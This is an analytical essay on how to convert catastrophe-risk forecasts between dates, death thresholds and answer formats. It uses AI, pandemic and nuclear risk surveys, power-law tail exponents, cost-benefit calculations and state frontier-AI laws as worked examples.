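The average annual risk can fall over time even if no possible world becomes safer. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the world is dangerous, with a catastrophe risk of 2% a year, and a 50% chance that it is completely safe. The average risk starts at 1% a year. The longer the world goes without a catastrophe, the more likely it is that the world is safe, so the average risk for the next year falls.

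| Years from now | Probability of a catastrophe so far | Chance that a surviving world is dangerous | Average annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 1% |
| 50 | 32% | 27% | 0.54% |
| 100 | 43% | 12% | 0.24% |

A constant risk of 1% a year would give 63% over the century instead of 43%. For a mixture like this, the constant-risk formula gives too high a probability when it extends a forecast to a later date, and too low a probability when it converts one to an earlier date.

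LEAP's forecasts for rapid AI progress could come from such a mixture. Someone who gave a 13% chance to a world with a 2% annual risk of catastrophe, and an 87% chance to a world with none, would put the probability of catastrophe at 1.1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, which are almost exactly the panel's medians. Their estimate of the annual risk would be lower after 2050 than before only because surviving until then would be good evidence that the world is safe.

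A real fall in danger would explain the medians just as well. The two explanations differ mainly in their forecasts for later dates. The mixture gives a 12.5% probability of catastrophe by 2200, while a risk that stays at its 2050–2100 level gives 19%. Asking a panel about 2200, or about how dangerous 2060 would be if no catastrophe had occurred by then, could help distinguish the two explanations.

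Mixing LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios has much less effect. If rapid progress has a 30% chance now, it has a 28% chance in a world that reaches 2100 without an AI catastrophe, because such a catastrophe is unlikely in either scenario. The correct way to combine the scenarios is to average their probabilities for each date and then calculate the interval rates. Averaging the annual rates first and then extending that average over the full period overstates the total. In the copy of Aird's database, the mean annual risk is 0.22%, which comes to 20% over a century, but the mean of the century figures is 18%.

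Not knowing the true rate has the same effect as a mixture. For solar storms, one of Samotsvety's methods starts from the 165 years that had passed since the 1859 storm and assumes an even chance of another such storm in the next 165. Samotsvety used the constant-risk formula to convert this to 4.1% per decade. But by the same reasoning, the chance of going another t years without such a storm is 165/(165 + t), which makes the probability for the next ten years 5.7%. This figure is higher because the annual risk is highest now and falls with each year without such a storm.

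### Five-year counting windows

Both the XPT and LEAP count deaths over five years, which makes it harder to say when a catastrophe happens. If a famine begins in 2029 and has killed a tenth of humanity by 2032, a forecaster might include it in a forecast for 2030 because it started before then, or leave it out because the death toll had not yet reached the threshold.

Suppose forecasters date a catastrophe from the moment its toll passes the threshold, and the toll takes two years on average to get there. A disaster then has to begin by the end of 2028 to count by 2030. LEAP's forecast for 2030 therefore covers disasters that begin within two and a half years instead of four and a half, which raises the annual risk with rapid progress from 0.22% to 0.40%. For a forecast to 2100, losing two years raises the annual risk by only about 3% in relative terms.

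The rates for 2030–2050 and 2050–2100 don't change, because the delay moves both ends of the interval back by the same amount. But the delay can change which period has the highest annual risk. With a two-year delay, the superforecasters' annual risk of a nuclear catastrophe before 2030 rises from 0.063% to 0.084%, which is higher than their annual risk for 2030–2050.

The superforecasters' answers on natural causes other than pandemics imply an annual risk before 2030 of only half the later rate, though asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions should be about as likely in one decade as in the next. The delay might also explain this difference, since a delay of four years would remove it. But four years seems long for an asteroid impact, so some forecasters may instead have rounded a very small number down.

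## Are forecasters' answers consistent enough to convert?

Converting a forecast to another death toll or date assumes that the original number reflects the toll and date in the question. Forecasts from members of the public often don't reflect them. Superforecasters do better, and the evidence on experts is mixed.

The XPT's survey of 912 college graduates gives the clearest reason for caution about converting estimates. When the researchers changed how people gave their answers, but kept the event and date the same, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000.

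### Percentages and odds

The graduates first answered in percentages. Their medians were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. Both fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. Karger recalls, in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, wondering whether the institute had needed the superforecasters and experts.

The institute then asked the same group again and gave them ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time people answered by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

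The follow-up changed the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. The format may have mattered because people mostly use percentages for fairly likely events, such as a party winning an election, and long odds for things like lotteries. The examples may also have suggested an answer, since 1 in 15 million is close to the odds for the newborn president. When the institute later removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number left on the list. Karger isn't sure whether they were badly miscalibrated or only meant that the risk was very low.

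Examples can improve an estimate too. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. So the public's second set of answers could be better or worse than the first.

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but as of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the second format on either group. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of 750.

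Earlier estimates could also have influenced the experts' answers. The XPT's background material on AI listed seven estimates of the risk, and four of them were 5%. One participant suspected that many others had treated Ord's 10% as the most pessimistic respectable answer and had not wanted to go above it.

Changing the format changed the ratio between answers much less than it changed the answers themselves. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first format and 50% in the second. A conversion that uses only the ratio between two answers may therefore still work when a change of format makes the answers themselves useless. It would fail if people chose the lowest number on the list for every question, because every ratio would then be 1.

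### When the number is not a probability

LEAP asked respondents what share of the panel would choose each of its AI progress scenarios as the best match for the world at the end of 2030, so the resulting figures are not probabilities of the scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, objected that the institute had presented them as probabilities. The institute then changed its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

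The difference matters to anyone who uses the 23% to combine LEAP's conditional forecasts. An expert might expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario simply because people disagree, and still give it only a 5% chance of being the most popular choice. If we treat every other scenario as slow, the overall probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is about 1.9% with a weight of 23%, and 1.2% with a weight of 5%.

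### Three questions about the same outcome

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for the research group AI Impacts (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause and date in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
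|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no date | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could lead to this outcome, so it can't be more probable than the outcome. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, because the means differ by 3.2 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.2, and the 2022 survey produced the same two medians. Perhaps the mention of lost control helped people imagine how the disaster could happen. The medians probably exaggerate the effect, since people favour round numbers like 5% and 10%, and the mean was only a fifth higher.

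The median was still 5% with the 100-year limit. That could be a considered view if researchers expect very capable AI within a century and expect any such disaster to come when it arrives. Or they may have paid little attention to the date.

In another question in the survey, respondents had to assume that AI would eventually outperform humans at every task, and divide 100% among several kinds of long-run outcome. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This category seems at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and the assumption should, if anything, raise the risk. But the mean was 9%, well below the means in the table, even though largely the same people answered both questions. Their answers were probably lower because they had to leave room for the other outcomes.

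Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent because the medians are all 5% or 10%. That is fair, and a factor of two is small compared with the XPT's factor of 750,000. But it could still hide a real difference between two panels.

The wording of questions about dates had a similar effect. Half the respondents estimated the probability that AI would reach a milestone by given years, and the other half estimated the years by which that probability would reach given levels. For AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's answers put the chance at 50% after 34 years, and the second group's after 17. If the annual chance is constant, these figures imply a chance within ten years of 18% for the first group and 33% for the second.

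AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. Grace wrote in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that the results "should be out soon", so it is worth checking for newer figures before converting these.

Researchers who reuse a question from another survey often change more than one thing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% from the audience at a Harvard event, for a question adapted from the first one in the table. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording was slightly different, people picked a range instead of writing a number, and more than two years had passed since the original survey. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap between the audience's median and the AI researchers' 5%.

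### Longer periods and separate causes

Scope insensitivity means giving nearly the same answer however large the thing being judged is. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman found that people in Toronto would pay about as much to clean up the lakes in one small part of Ontario as to clean up every lake in the province. He suspected that forecasters would likewise give nearly the same answer for short and long periods of time.

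Barbara Mellers, who ran forecasting tournaments with Tetlock, tested whether forecasters' answers are consistent across time horizons by asking for the chance that the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad would fall within three months or within six. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six, while superforecasters gave 15% and 24%. If the risk were constant, 40% over three months would become 64% over six, and 15% would become 28%. The superforecasters came close to the constant-risk figure, and the ordinary forecasters almost ignored the extra three months.

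The XPT's public survey shows the same weakness over decades. The median chance of extinction from nuclear weapons was 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. At a constant annual risk, 1% by 2030 would become 3.5% by 2050 and 9% by 2100, so extending the public's 2030 forecast to 2100 would give nearly five times their own answer. The superforecasters did respond to the date, but their medians rose faster than a constant risk implies, from 0.001% to 0.01% and then 0.074%.

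Asking about causes separately can inflate the total. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%. When people judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. Naming a cause reminds people of cases they overlook when given only a general description.

The XPT superforecasters' medians don't show this pattern, but those forecasters had months to think about the questions. In a quick survey, adding up the answers for each cause is likely to give too high a total, even when the causes don't overlap.

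### Zeros and averages

Some XPT participants gave extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly zero. Five of the 157 who answered did so for extinction from any cause, seven of 163 for AI, ten of 161 for nuclear weapons, and nine of 159 for natural causes other than pathogens. Superforecasters gave 25 of these 31 zeros.

An estimate of zero stays zero under any conversion, because it implies an event rate of zero for every period. Most of these people probably meant that the risk was too small to bother with. Three others gave nuclear extinction a chance of about 1 in 100 billion or less, which for most purposes is the same as zero.

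Zeros cause the most trouble for the geometric mean, which multiplies all n answers together and takes the nth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The table therefore leaves zeros out. It shows three ways of summarising the annual risks implied by all participants' forecasts for 2100.

| Extinction from | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 0.029% | 0.165% | 0.014% |
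| AI | 0.013% | 0.120% | 0.0055% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.0013% | 0.021% | 0.00094% |
| Other natural causes | 0.000064% | 0.0084% | 0.000047% |

The mean is 12 times the geometric mean for all causes and 179 times for other natural causes. Leaving out the zeros raises the geometric mean. If each of the ten people who gave zero for nuclear weapons had instead given an annual risk of one in a billion, the geometric mean would fall by over 40%, and with one in a quadrillion it would fall by three quarters. The median hardly depends on which very low number replaces the zeros.

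The mean has the opposite weakness, because it depends heavily on the highest answers. One forecaster's estimate of 0.885% a year accounts for about 70% of the mean for other natural causes. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' errors have such fat tails that the average may never stabilize, however many forecasts are added. This applies more to forecasts of quantities, such as death tolls, than to probabilities. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so their mean eventually stabilizes, but that may take far more than a few dozen forecasters.

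The mean, geometric mean and median also behave differently in a conversion. If each forecaster's probabilities for the separate causes add up to their total, the mean probabilities do too. The ratio of two geometric means equals the geometric mean of the forecasters' own ratios, which avoids the problem with dividing one median by another, provided nobody answers zero. If a conversion applies the same formula to everyone and keeps their answers in the same order, as assuming a constant annual risk does, converting the median gives the same result as converting every answer and then taking the median. With an even number of forecasters, the two results are only approximately equal.

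The mean of a group's forecasts can't be converted directly to a different period. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of catastrophe over 78 years and another gives zero. Assuming a constant annual risk, their mean of 45% converts to 6% over eight years. Converting each answer before averaging gives 21% and zero, so the correct mean is 10.5%.

Disagreement between forecasters matters more than any of these choices. For extinction from AI, the annual risk at the 95th percentile of forecasts was 489,000 times the risk at the 5th, even excluding forecasts of zero.

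### What 38 resolved questions can show

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation.

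This is decent evidence for using a panel's median on short-term questions, but it provides little evidence about the far end of an exceedance curve. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none of them happens, the second forecaster looks better, because that outcome has a 74% chance under the second forecast and a 5% chance under the first. Thirty-eight questions, most of them not about rare disasters, are too few for that comparison. Telling 0.01% from 0.001% would take tens of thousands of events.

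Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The tournament's organisers also found that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term. They suggest that people may look harder for evidence that supports their views when they don't risk being embarrassed by a wrong forecast soon.

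The study is relevant to converting estimates from one date to another. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Doubts about AI's progress were a main reason for the very low forecasts of catastrophe by 2030, so these errors suggest that many forecasters placed the risk too late. They did not necessarily underestimate the total risk by 2100.

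### Asking better questions

Researchers can spare readers most conversions by asking forecasters about more thresholds and dates. A survey on engineered pathogens might ask for the probability of at least 1 million, 80 million and 800 million deaths, each by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Readers could use those nine answers directly in most cases and interpolate between them in the rest.

Asking more questions about each hazard would take more of the forecasters' time. One superforecaster in the XPT complained that the debates were spread too thinly over 59 questions. But nine questions about one hazard need much less research than nine about different hazards, so it would be better to cover fewer hazards in more detail.

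A full distribution could be an even better solution if surveys covered the tail, but they often ask only for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. If a forecaster thinks a pathogen has a 4% chance of killing at least 80 million people, that toll is at the 96th percentile, and the answer at the 90th percentile will be a much lower toll. To cover the tail, the survey would have to ask for the 99th or 99.9th percentile, or ask directly for the probability of each death toll.

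Forecasters need practice and a suitable answer format to estimate very small probabilities. Avital Morris, who wrote up the institute's plans after the XPT, explains that people often treat tiny probabilities as zero but overestimate them when asked about them. Morris suggests asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as death by lightning. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose training people on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, where researchers know the right answer. Early results from an experiment led by Atanasov suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers, but the experiment had only a few hundred participants by 2024.

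Conditional questions can link near-term events to distant ones. In an example from Karger and colleagues, forecasters estimate whether AI will pass a programming test by 2030, then whether economic growth will exceed 15% a year by 2045, and then whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The example's probability of catastrophe ranges from 1% to 20%, depending on the first two outcomes. Once the test result is known, readers can drop the branches that didn't happen instead of rescaling an old estimate.

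One XPT participant speculated that people answering long chains of such questions drift towards 50% on steps they can't picture clearly. Four steps at 50% would give a final probability of about 6%, whatever the subject. Asking forecasters for the final probability directly as well would show whether their two answers agree.

Survey software could make that comparison while people are still answering and flag a probability that rises with the death toll or falls as the deadline moves later. One XPT participant remembered seeing forecasts that gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which such a check would have caught. The software could also flag an overall probability of 8% from someone who gave 1% for slow AI progress, 5% for rapid progress and something in between for moderate progress.

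When a consistency check finds a conflict between answers, researchers should ask the forecaster to reconsider instead of correcting the numbers for them, because only the forecaster knows which answer was the mistake. Researchers should also keep the original answers so that readers can see how much the check changed them. The check can't show whether 5% or 1 in 15 million is closer to the true risk of extinction, since either could belong to a consistent set of answers.

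## How are converted forecasts used, and how large are the errors?

How much an error in a converted forecast matters depends on the decision the forecast is used for. Clancy would have reached the same main result about the benefits of faster science even if estimated pandemic deaths had been twice as high. But reasonable conversions of one AI survey's result differ by a factor of 160, so the converted result can match either of two panels that disagree with each other, depending on the conversion used.

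### Expected deaths

Expected deaths are the average of all possible death tolls, weighted by their probabilities. They equal the area under the exceedance curve, as long as neither axis is logarithmic. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that kills exactly three people, and otherwise nobody dies. The probability of at least one death is 10%, and so are the probabilities of at least two and at least three. Adding them gives 0.3, the same as 10% of three deaths. In general,

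expected deaths = P(at least 1) + P(at least 2) + P(at least 3) + …

Under a power law, events that kill ten times as many people are 10^α times as rare, so each tenfold band of death tolls contributes 10^(1−α) times as many expected deaths as the band below it. That is about three times as many if α is 0.5, twice as many if α is 0.71, and a third as many if α is 1.5. When α is below 1, the largest events account for most of the expected deaths, so the total depends heavily on the maximum death toll assumed.

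The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100. If α is 0.71 and the maximum toll is 8 billion, such pandemics account for 35 million expected deaths. Extinction accounts for 12 million of these, although only about one in 26 of the pandemics would cause it. The total rises to 62 million if α is 0.5 and falls to 22 million if α is 0.9.

The earlier test on the XPT showed that this curve overstates the superforecasters' probability of extinction. If we use their own forecasts for the death of 10% of humanity and for extinction, and apply the power law only between those two points, the estimate falls from 35 million to 27 million.

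### Clancy's cost-benefit analysis

Clancy used expected deaths to judge whether speeding up science does more good than harm. An extra year of scientific progress makes people richer and healthier, but it also brings forward the time of perils.

Clancy introduces the calculation with a parent who could halt science for a year. If science continues, the child spends one more year in the time of perils, with an extra risk d of dying. The child's death would also prevent the birth of a grandchild, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. If science continues, the grandchild's lifetime welfare rises by 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The loss equals the gain when 2d is 0.386%, or d is about 0.2% a year.

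Clancy's full models cover the whole population and give a break-even of 0.15% a year, or 0.13% with a more realistic treatment of health. An increase of 0.15% is equivalent to having a pandemic every six and a half years that kills 1% of humanity.

To compare the XPT's forecasts with the break-even, Clancy turned them into annual mortality in three steps.

1. Find the annual probability of pandemics that kill 1% to 10% of humanity, of those that kill more than 10%, and of extinction.
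2. Multiply each probability by the average share of humanity killed. Clancy assumed 2%, 20% and 100%.
3. Add the results, and subtract the same total for the years before the time of perils.

| Annual mortality in the time of perils | 1% to 10% die | More than 10% die | Extinction | Total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0013% | 0.0026% | 0.0002% | 0.0041% | 0.0021% |
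| Experts | 0.0098% | 0.0134% | 0.0228% | 0.0460% | 0.0385% |

Pandemics that kill more than 10% of humanity account for about two thirds of the superforecasters' total and four fifths of the experts', although they make up less than a fifth of the pandemics in each group's forecasts.

The experts' increase is about 20 times the superforecasters'. Clancy equates the superforecasters' increase to one more year like 2021 of the COVID-19 pandemic every 48 years, and the experts' to one every two and a half years. Both increases are well below the break-even point, so on mortality alone Clancy favours faster science.

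Clancy's averages of 2% and 20% are probably a little low. A power law gives averages that low only if α is about 1.7, much higher than the estimates for epidemics. With α between 0.5 and 0.9, the averages are about 3% and 30%. The next table repeats the calculation for the experts, using different averages and start dates and adjusting the annual risks each time to fit the same forecasts.

| Start of the time of perils | Clancy's averages | α = 0.9 | α = 0.5 |
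|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.031% | 0.034% | 0.037% |
| 2037 | 0.039% | 0.044% | 0.048% |
| 2045 | 0.056% | 0.065% | 0.072% |

The highest of these figures is only a little over half of the lower break-even, and the superforecasters' increase stays below 0.01% over the same range. Assuming a start in 2049 would raise the experts' figure to about 0.13%, but it would also imply a more than 90% chance that at least one pandemic kills over 1% of humanity by 2100, compared with the 10.25% the experts gave.

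The result is much less secure if extinction counts for more than the deaths it causes. Clancy also considers the value of the future that extinction would prevent, measured in years of the welfare of everyone alive today. Faster science does more harm than good if that future is worth more than roughly 95 to 470 such years under the experts' forecasts, or more than 19,000 to 91,000 under the superforecasters'.

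Clancy mentions the economist Tyler Cowen's view that Earth will have around 10 billion people for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. On this view, extinction risk should be taken seriously if the experts are right, but it might not be the main concern if the superforecasters are right.

The annual extinction risk derived from the experts' forecasts is 140 times the risk derived from the superforecasters'. Their median forecasts for 2100, 1% and 0.01%, differ by a factor of 100. The gap widens because Clancy adjusts for the chance of a completely changed world, which raises the experts' figure to 1.43% but hardly changes the superforecasters'.

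If the XPT had not asked about extinction, Clancy could have used the same power law to extend both groups' answers for 10% of humanity. The superforecasters' estimated extinction risk would then be 16 times higher, and their break-even would fall to between 1,200 and 5,700 years. The gap between the two groups would shrink from a factor of 140 to about 7, which is also the gap between their estimates of the annual risk of a pandemic that kills more than 10%. The conversion would hide most of the disagreement, because the groups disagree mainly about whether a terrible pandemic could kill everyone.

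### Can one exponent reconcile the Delphi study with the XPT?

In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the panel's mean probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. In the XPT, the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35% among AI experts and 0.01% among superforecasters. The XPT's threshold for a catastrophe is about 800 million deaths, which is 800 times the Delphi study's threshold of one million.

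The Delphi figure corresponds to an event rate of 0.242, and the XPT experts' figure to 0.0035. The tail index that would reconcile them is

α = ln(0.242/0.0035) / ln(800) = 0.63

Across the confidence interval, α ranges only from 0.59 to 0.67. The XPT's forecasts also covered eight years, while the Delphi study's covered five. If the XPT's experts thought the risk was the same every year, only five eighths of it falls within the Delphi study's period, and α rises to 0.70. If they expected nearly all of the risk in the last five years, α stays at 0.63.

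These values are close to the exponents for wars and epidemics, which is consistent with the two groups of experts agreeing about AI and differing only in the death toll they considered. Reconciling the Delphi panel's forecasts with the superforecasters' would take an α of about 1.2.

The apparent agreement means little, because the studies differ in much more than the death toll. The Delphi panel could also count $100 billion of damage or severe intangible harm as a catastrophe. If only half of the 21.5% is for more than a million deaths, α falls to 0.52, and if only a tenth is, it falls to 0.27.

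The Delphi figure is also a mean. If the panel's median were 10%, comparing medians would give an α of 0.51, even if every expert had been thinking only of deaths.

The XPT's forecasts date from 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI. LEAP's 2026 survey is closer in time to the Delphi study and uses nearly the same threshold as the XPT. Its expert medians for 2030 were 0.08% with slow AI progress and 1% with rapid progress, which give α values of 0.85 and 0.48.

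The Delphi panel had to assume that nobody would add new safeguards specific to AI, whereas XPT participants could assume that people would respond to the danger. This should make the Delphi estimate higher than the XPT's, but the difference in the causes covered should make it lower. Dangerous capabilities are only one of the Delphi study's 24 risks, while the XPT's question covered AI as a whole, so a Delphi estimate for all of AI should be at least 21.5%. The two studies also used different panels of experts.

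Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as averages that reflect "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and that depend on their severity scale, five-year period and scenario. They add that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm. They are less careful when they cite the XPT as estimating roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century, because that is the AI experts' median and the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

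To show how much uncertainty remains, the next table converts the 21.5% in the other direction, to a threshold of 800 million deaths. The result depends on α and on how much of the 21.5% is for events with more than a million deaths. There is no historical exponent for AI disasters, so the table uses the range for epidemics.

| Part of the 21.5% that is for more than a million deaths | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.9 |
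|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85% | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| Half | 0.40% | 0.11% | 0.03% |
| A tenth | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.005% |

The results run from 0.005% to 0.85%, a factor of about 160. The XPT experts' 0.35% and the superforecasters' 0.01% both fall inside that range, so we can't use the Delphi study to judge which was closer. Asking the Delphi panel about deaths alone would have narrowed the range, but the choice of α would still change the result by a factor of about 14.

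### Thresholds in law and company policy

A government or company might want to know the likelihood of the harms its rules cover. LEAP's harm event looks like a good match for the new state AI laws because both use a threshold of 50 people.

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to serious harm in one of three ways (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A frontier model is roughly one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

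New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Legislature, 2026), uses the same definition as California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

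| | LEAP's harm event | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| People | At least 50 deaths | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Money | $100 billion in damages | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property |
| Cause | Any AI-driven event | A frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades its developer's or user's control |
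| Likelihood | A probability by a given date | "Foreseeable and material", with no number |

The laws count serious injuries and set a financial threshold a hundred times lower than LEAP's question does, so they cover some events that the question leaves out. But they leave out others that it includes, such as many of the infrastructure failures that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected. An ordinary software error that shut down a hospital's power would probably not fit any of the laws' three causes, and the laws exclude lawful activity by the federal government. LEAP's estimate of 62% by 2050 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the probability of the harm these laws describe.

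A rough conversion gives a wide range of probabilities for the legal threshold. Suppose an AI disaster seriously injures two people for every person it kills. The legal threshold then corresponds to about 17 deaths, a third of LEAP's threshold. LEAP's experts gave their harm event a probability of about 16% by 2031, or 19% if the annual risk is constant. If deaths account for all of that probability, combining these estimates with values of α between 0.5 and 0.9 gives a probability of 26% to 43% for the lower threshold. If only a quarter of those events have one of the three listed causes, the range falls to between 7% and 13%.

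The lower financial threshold could raise these figures again. With the same values of α, cutting the threshold from $100 billion to $1 billion would make qualifying losses 10 to 63 times as frequent. But those values come from death tolls and may not apply to financial losses. The Metaculus question on AI malfunctions is a better guide to financial damage because it has the same $1 billion threshold as the laws, although it covers different causes.

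Under an amending bill from the New York State Legislature, a fall in share value does not count as damage to property. If some of LEAP's forecasters counted a $100 billion fall in share value as damage, their estimates would cover events that New York's law excludes.

Legal thresholds can also change. An earlier draft of California's bill required harm to more than 100 people, and the final version lowered the threshold to 50, according to analyses by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. With α between 0.5 and 0.9, halving the threshold raises the event rate by 41% to 87%. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), so anyone using the current wording should check for amendments.

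None of these calculations can show whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", because neither law sets a probability at which a risk becomes material. A developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework regardless of its own forecast of harm.

Both laws leave large developers to set the thresholds in those frameworks, which concern what a model can do, not how many people it has harmed. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, covered capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Converting LEAP's forecast from a threshold of 50 deaths to one of 2,000 would divide the event rate by between 6 and 28. A company would still need to estimate how likely a model with a given capability is to cause that harm.

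The incident reports required by the laws may eventually provide better evidence than these conversions. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about critical safety incidents every year from 2027, and New York's new AI office must do so from 2028. Even a few years of these reports would help forecasters estimate how often small incidents happen, though the reports would reveal little about disasters that kill millions.

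### Beyond a single probability

A range of values for α shows how uncertain a conversion is, but not how much evidence supported the original forecast. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability combines two kinds of uncertainty that decision-makers should see separately. One is randomness, such as which side of a die will land face up. The other is ignorance, such as not knowing what is printed on its sides.

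Lohn imagines a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. Three different numbers are reasonable answers to slightly different questions about rolling a star. One side in six certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls its Belief. Up to four sides could have a star, since only two are known to be blank, so its Plausibility is 4/6. Assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones gives a probability of 1/3.

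Applying this approach to a forecast gives three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Lohn shows that a forecast of 25% could come from someone whose numbers are 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or from someone whose numbers are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The second person thinks a catastrophe is almost entirely plausible but has hardly any evidence either way. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell which of the two made the forecast.

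Lohn proposes asking two questions alongside the usual one: how strong is the evidence that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? This would be especially useful for the Delphi study, because if most of the panel's 21.5% came from ignorance, more research could change that figure a lot.

Forecasters could also give one exceedance curve for Belief and another for Plausibility, instead of a single curve, because neither number can rise as the threshold rises. Any evidence that a disaster will kill at least 800 million people is also evidence that it will kill at least a million. But the power-law formula doesn't automatically apply to these curves, and the gap between them should usually be wider at thresholds further from the ones the panel considered.

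Lohn's questions are most useful as an addition to a forecast. The extra numbers they produce can't replace probabilities in a calculation like Clancy's. If the evidence is consistent with extra mortality of anywhere from almost zero to 1% a year, the true value could be on either side of the break-even, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give each side. Lohn also warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on the probability, particularly after analysts combine the judgments of experts who contradict one another. Forecasters who struggle to give consistent probabilities may not find it any easier to quantify their ignorance.

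### What to state with a converted figure

Anyone who publishes a converted forecast should give the original figure, the question asked, who answered it and when, and whether the figure is a mean or a median. They should also give the conversion method, the values of α or the annual risks they assumed, and the resulting range. They should state any difference they could not correct for, such as a financial threshold, next to the number rather than in a footnote.

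For the Delphi study, a complete statement might read: "The probability of at least 800 million deaths from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 is between 0.06% and 0.85%. This range is converted from a mean forecast of 21.5% among experts surveyed in late 2025, for more than a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or comparable intangible harm, if nobody adds new safeguards. The conversion assumes a power law with α from 0.5 to 0.9, and that the whole 21.5% is for deaths, so the true range may be much lower." A reader who saw only "0.2%" could not tell that the experts never considered a death toll of 800 million.
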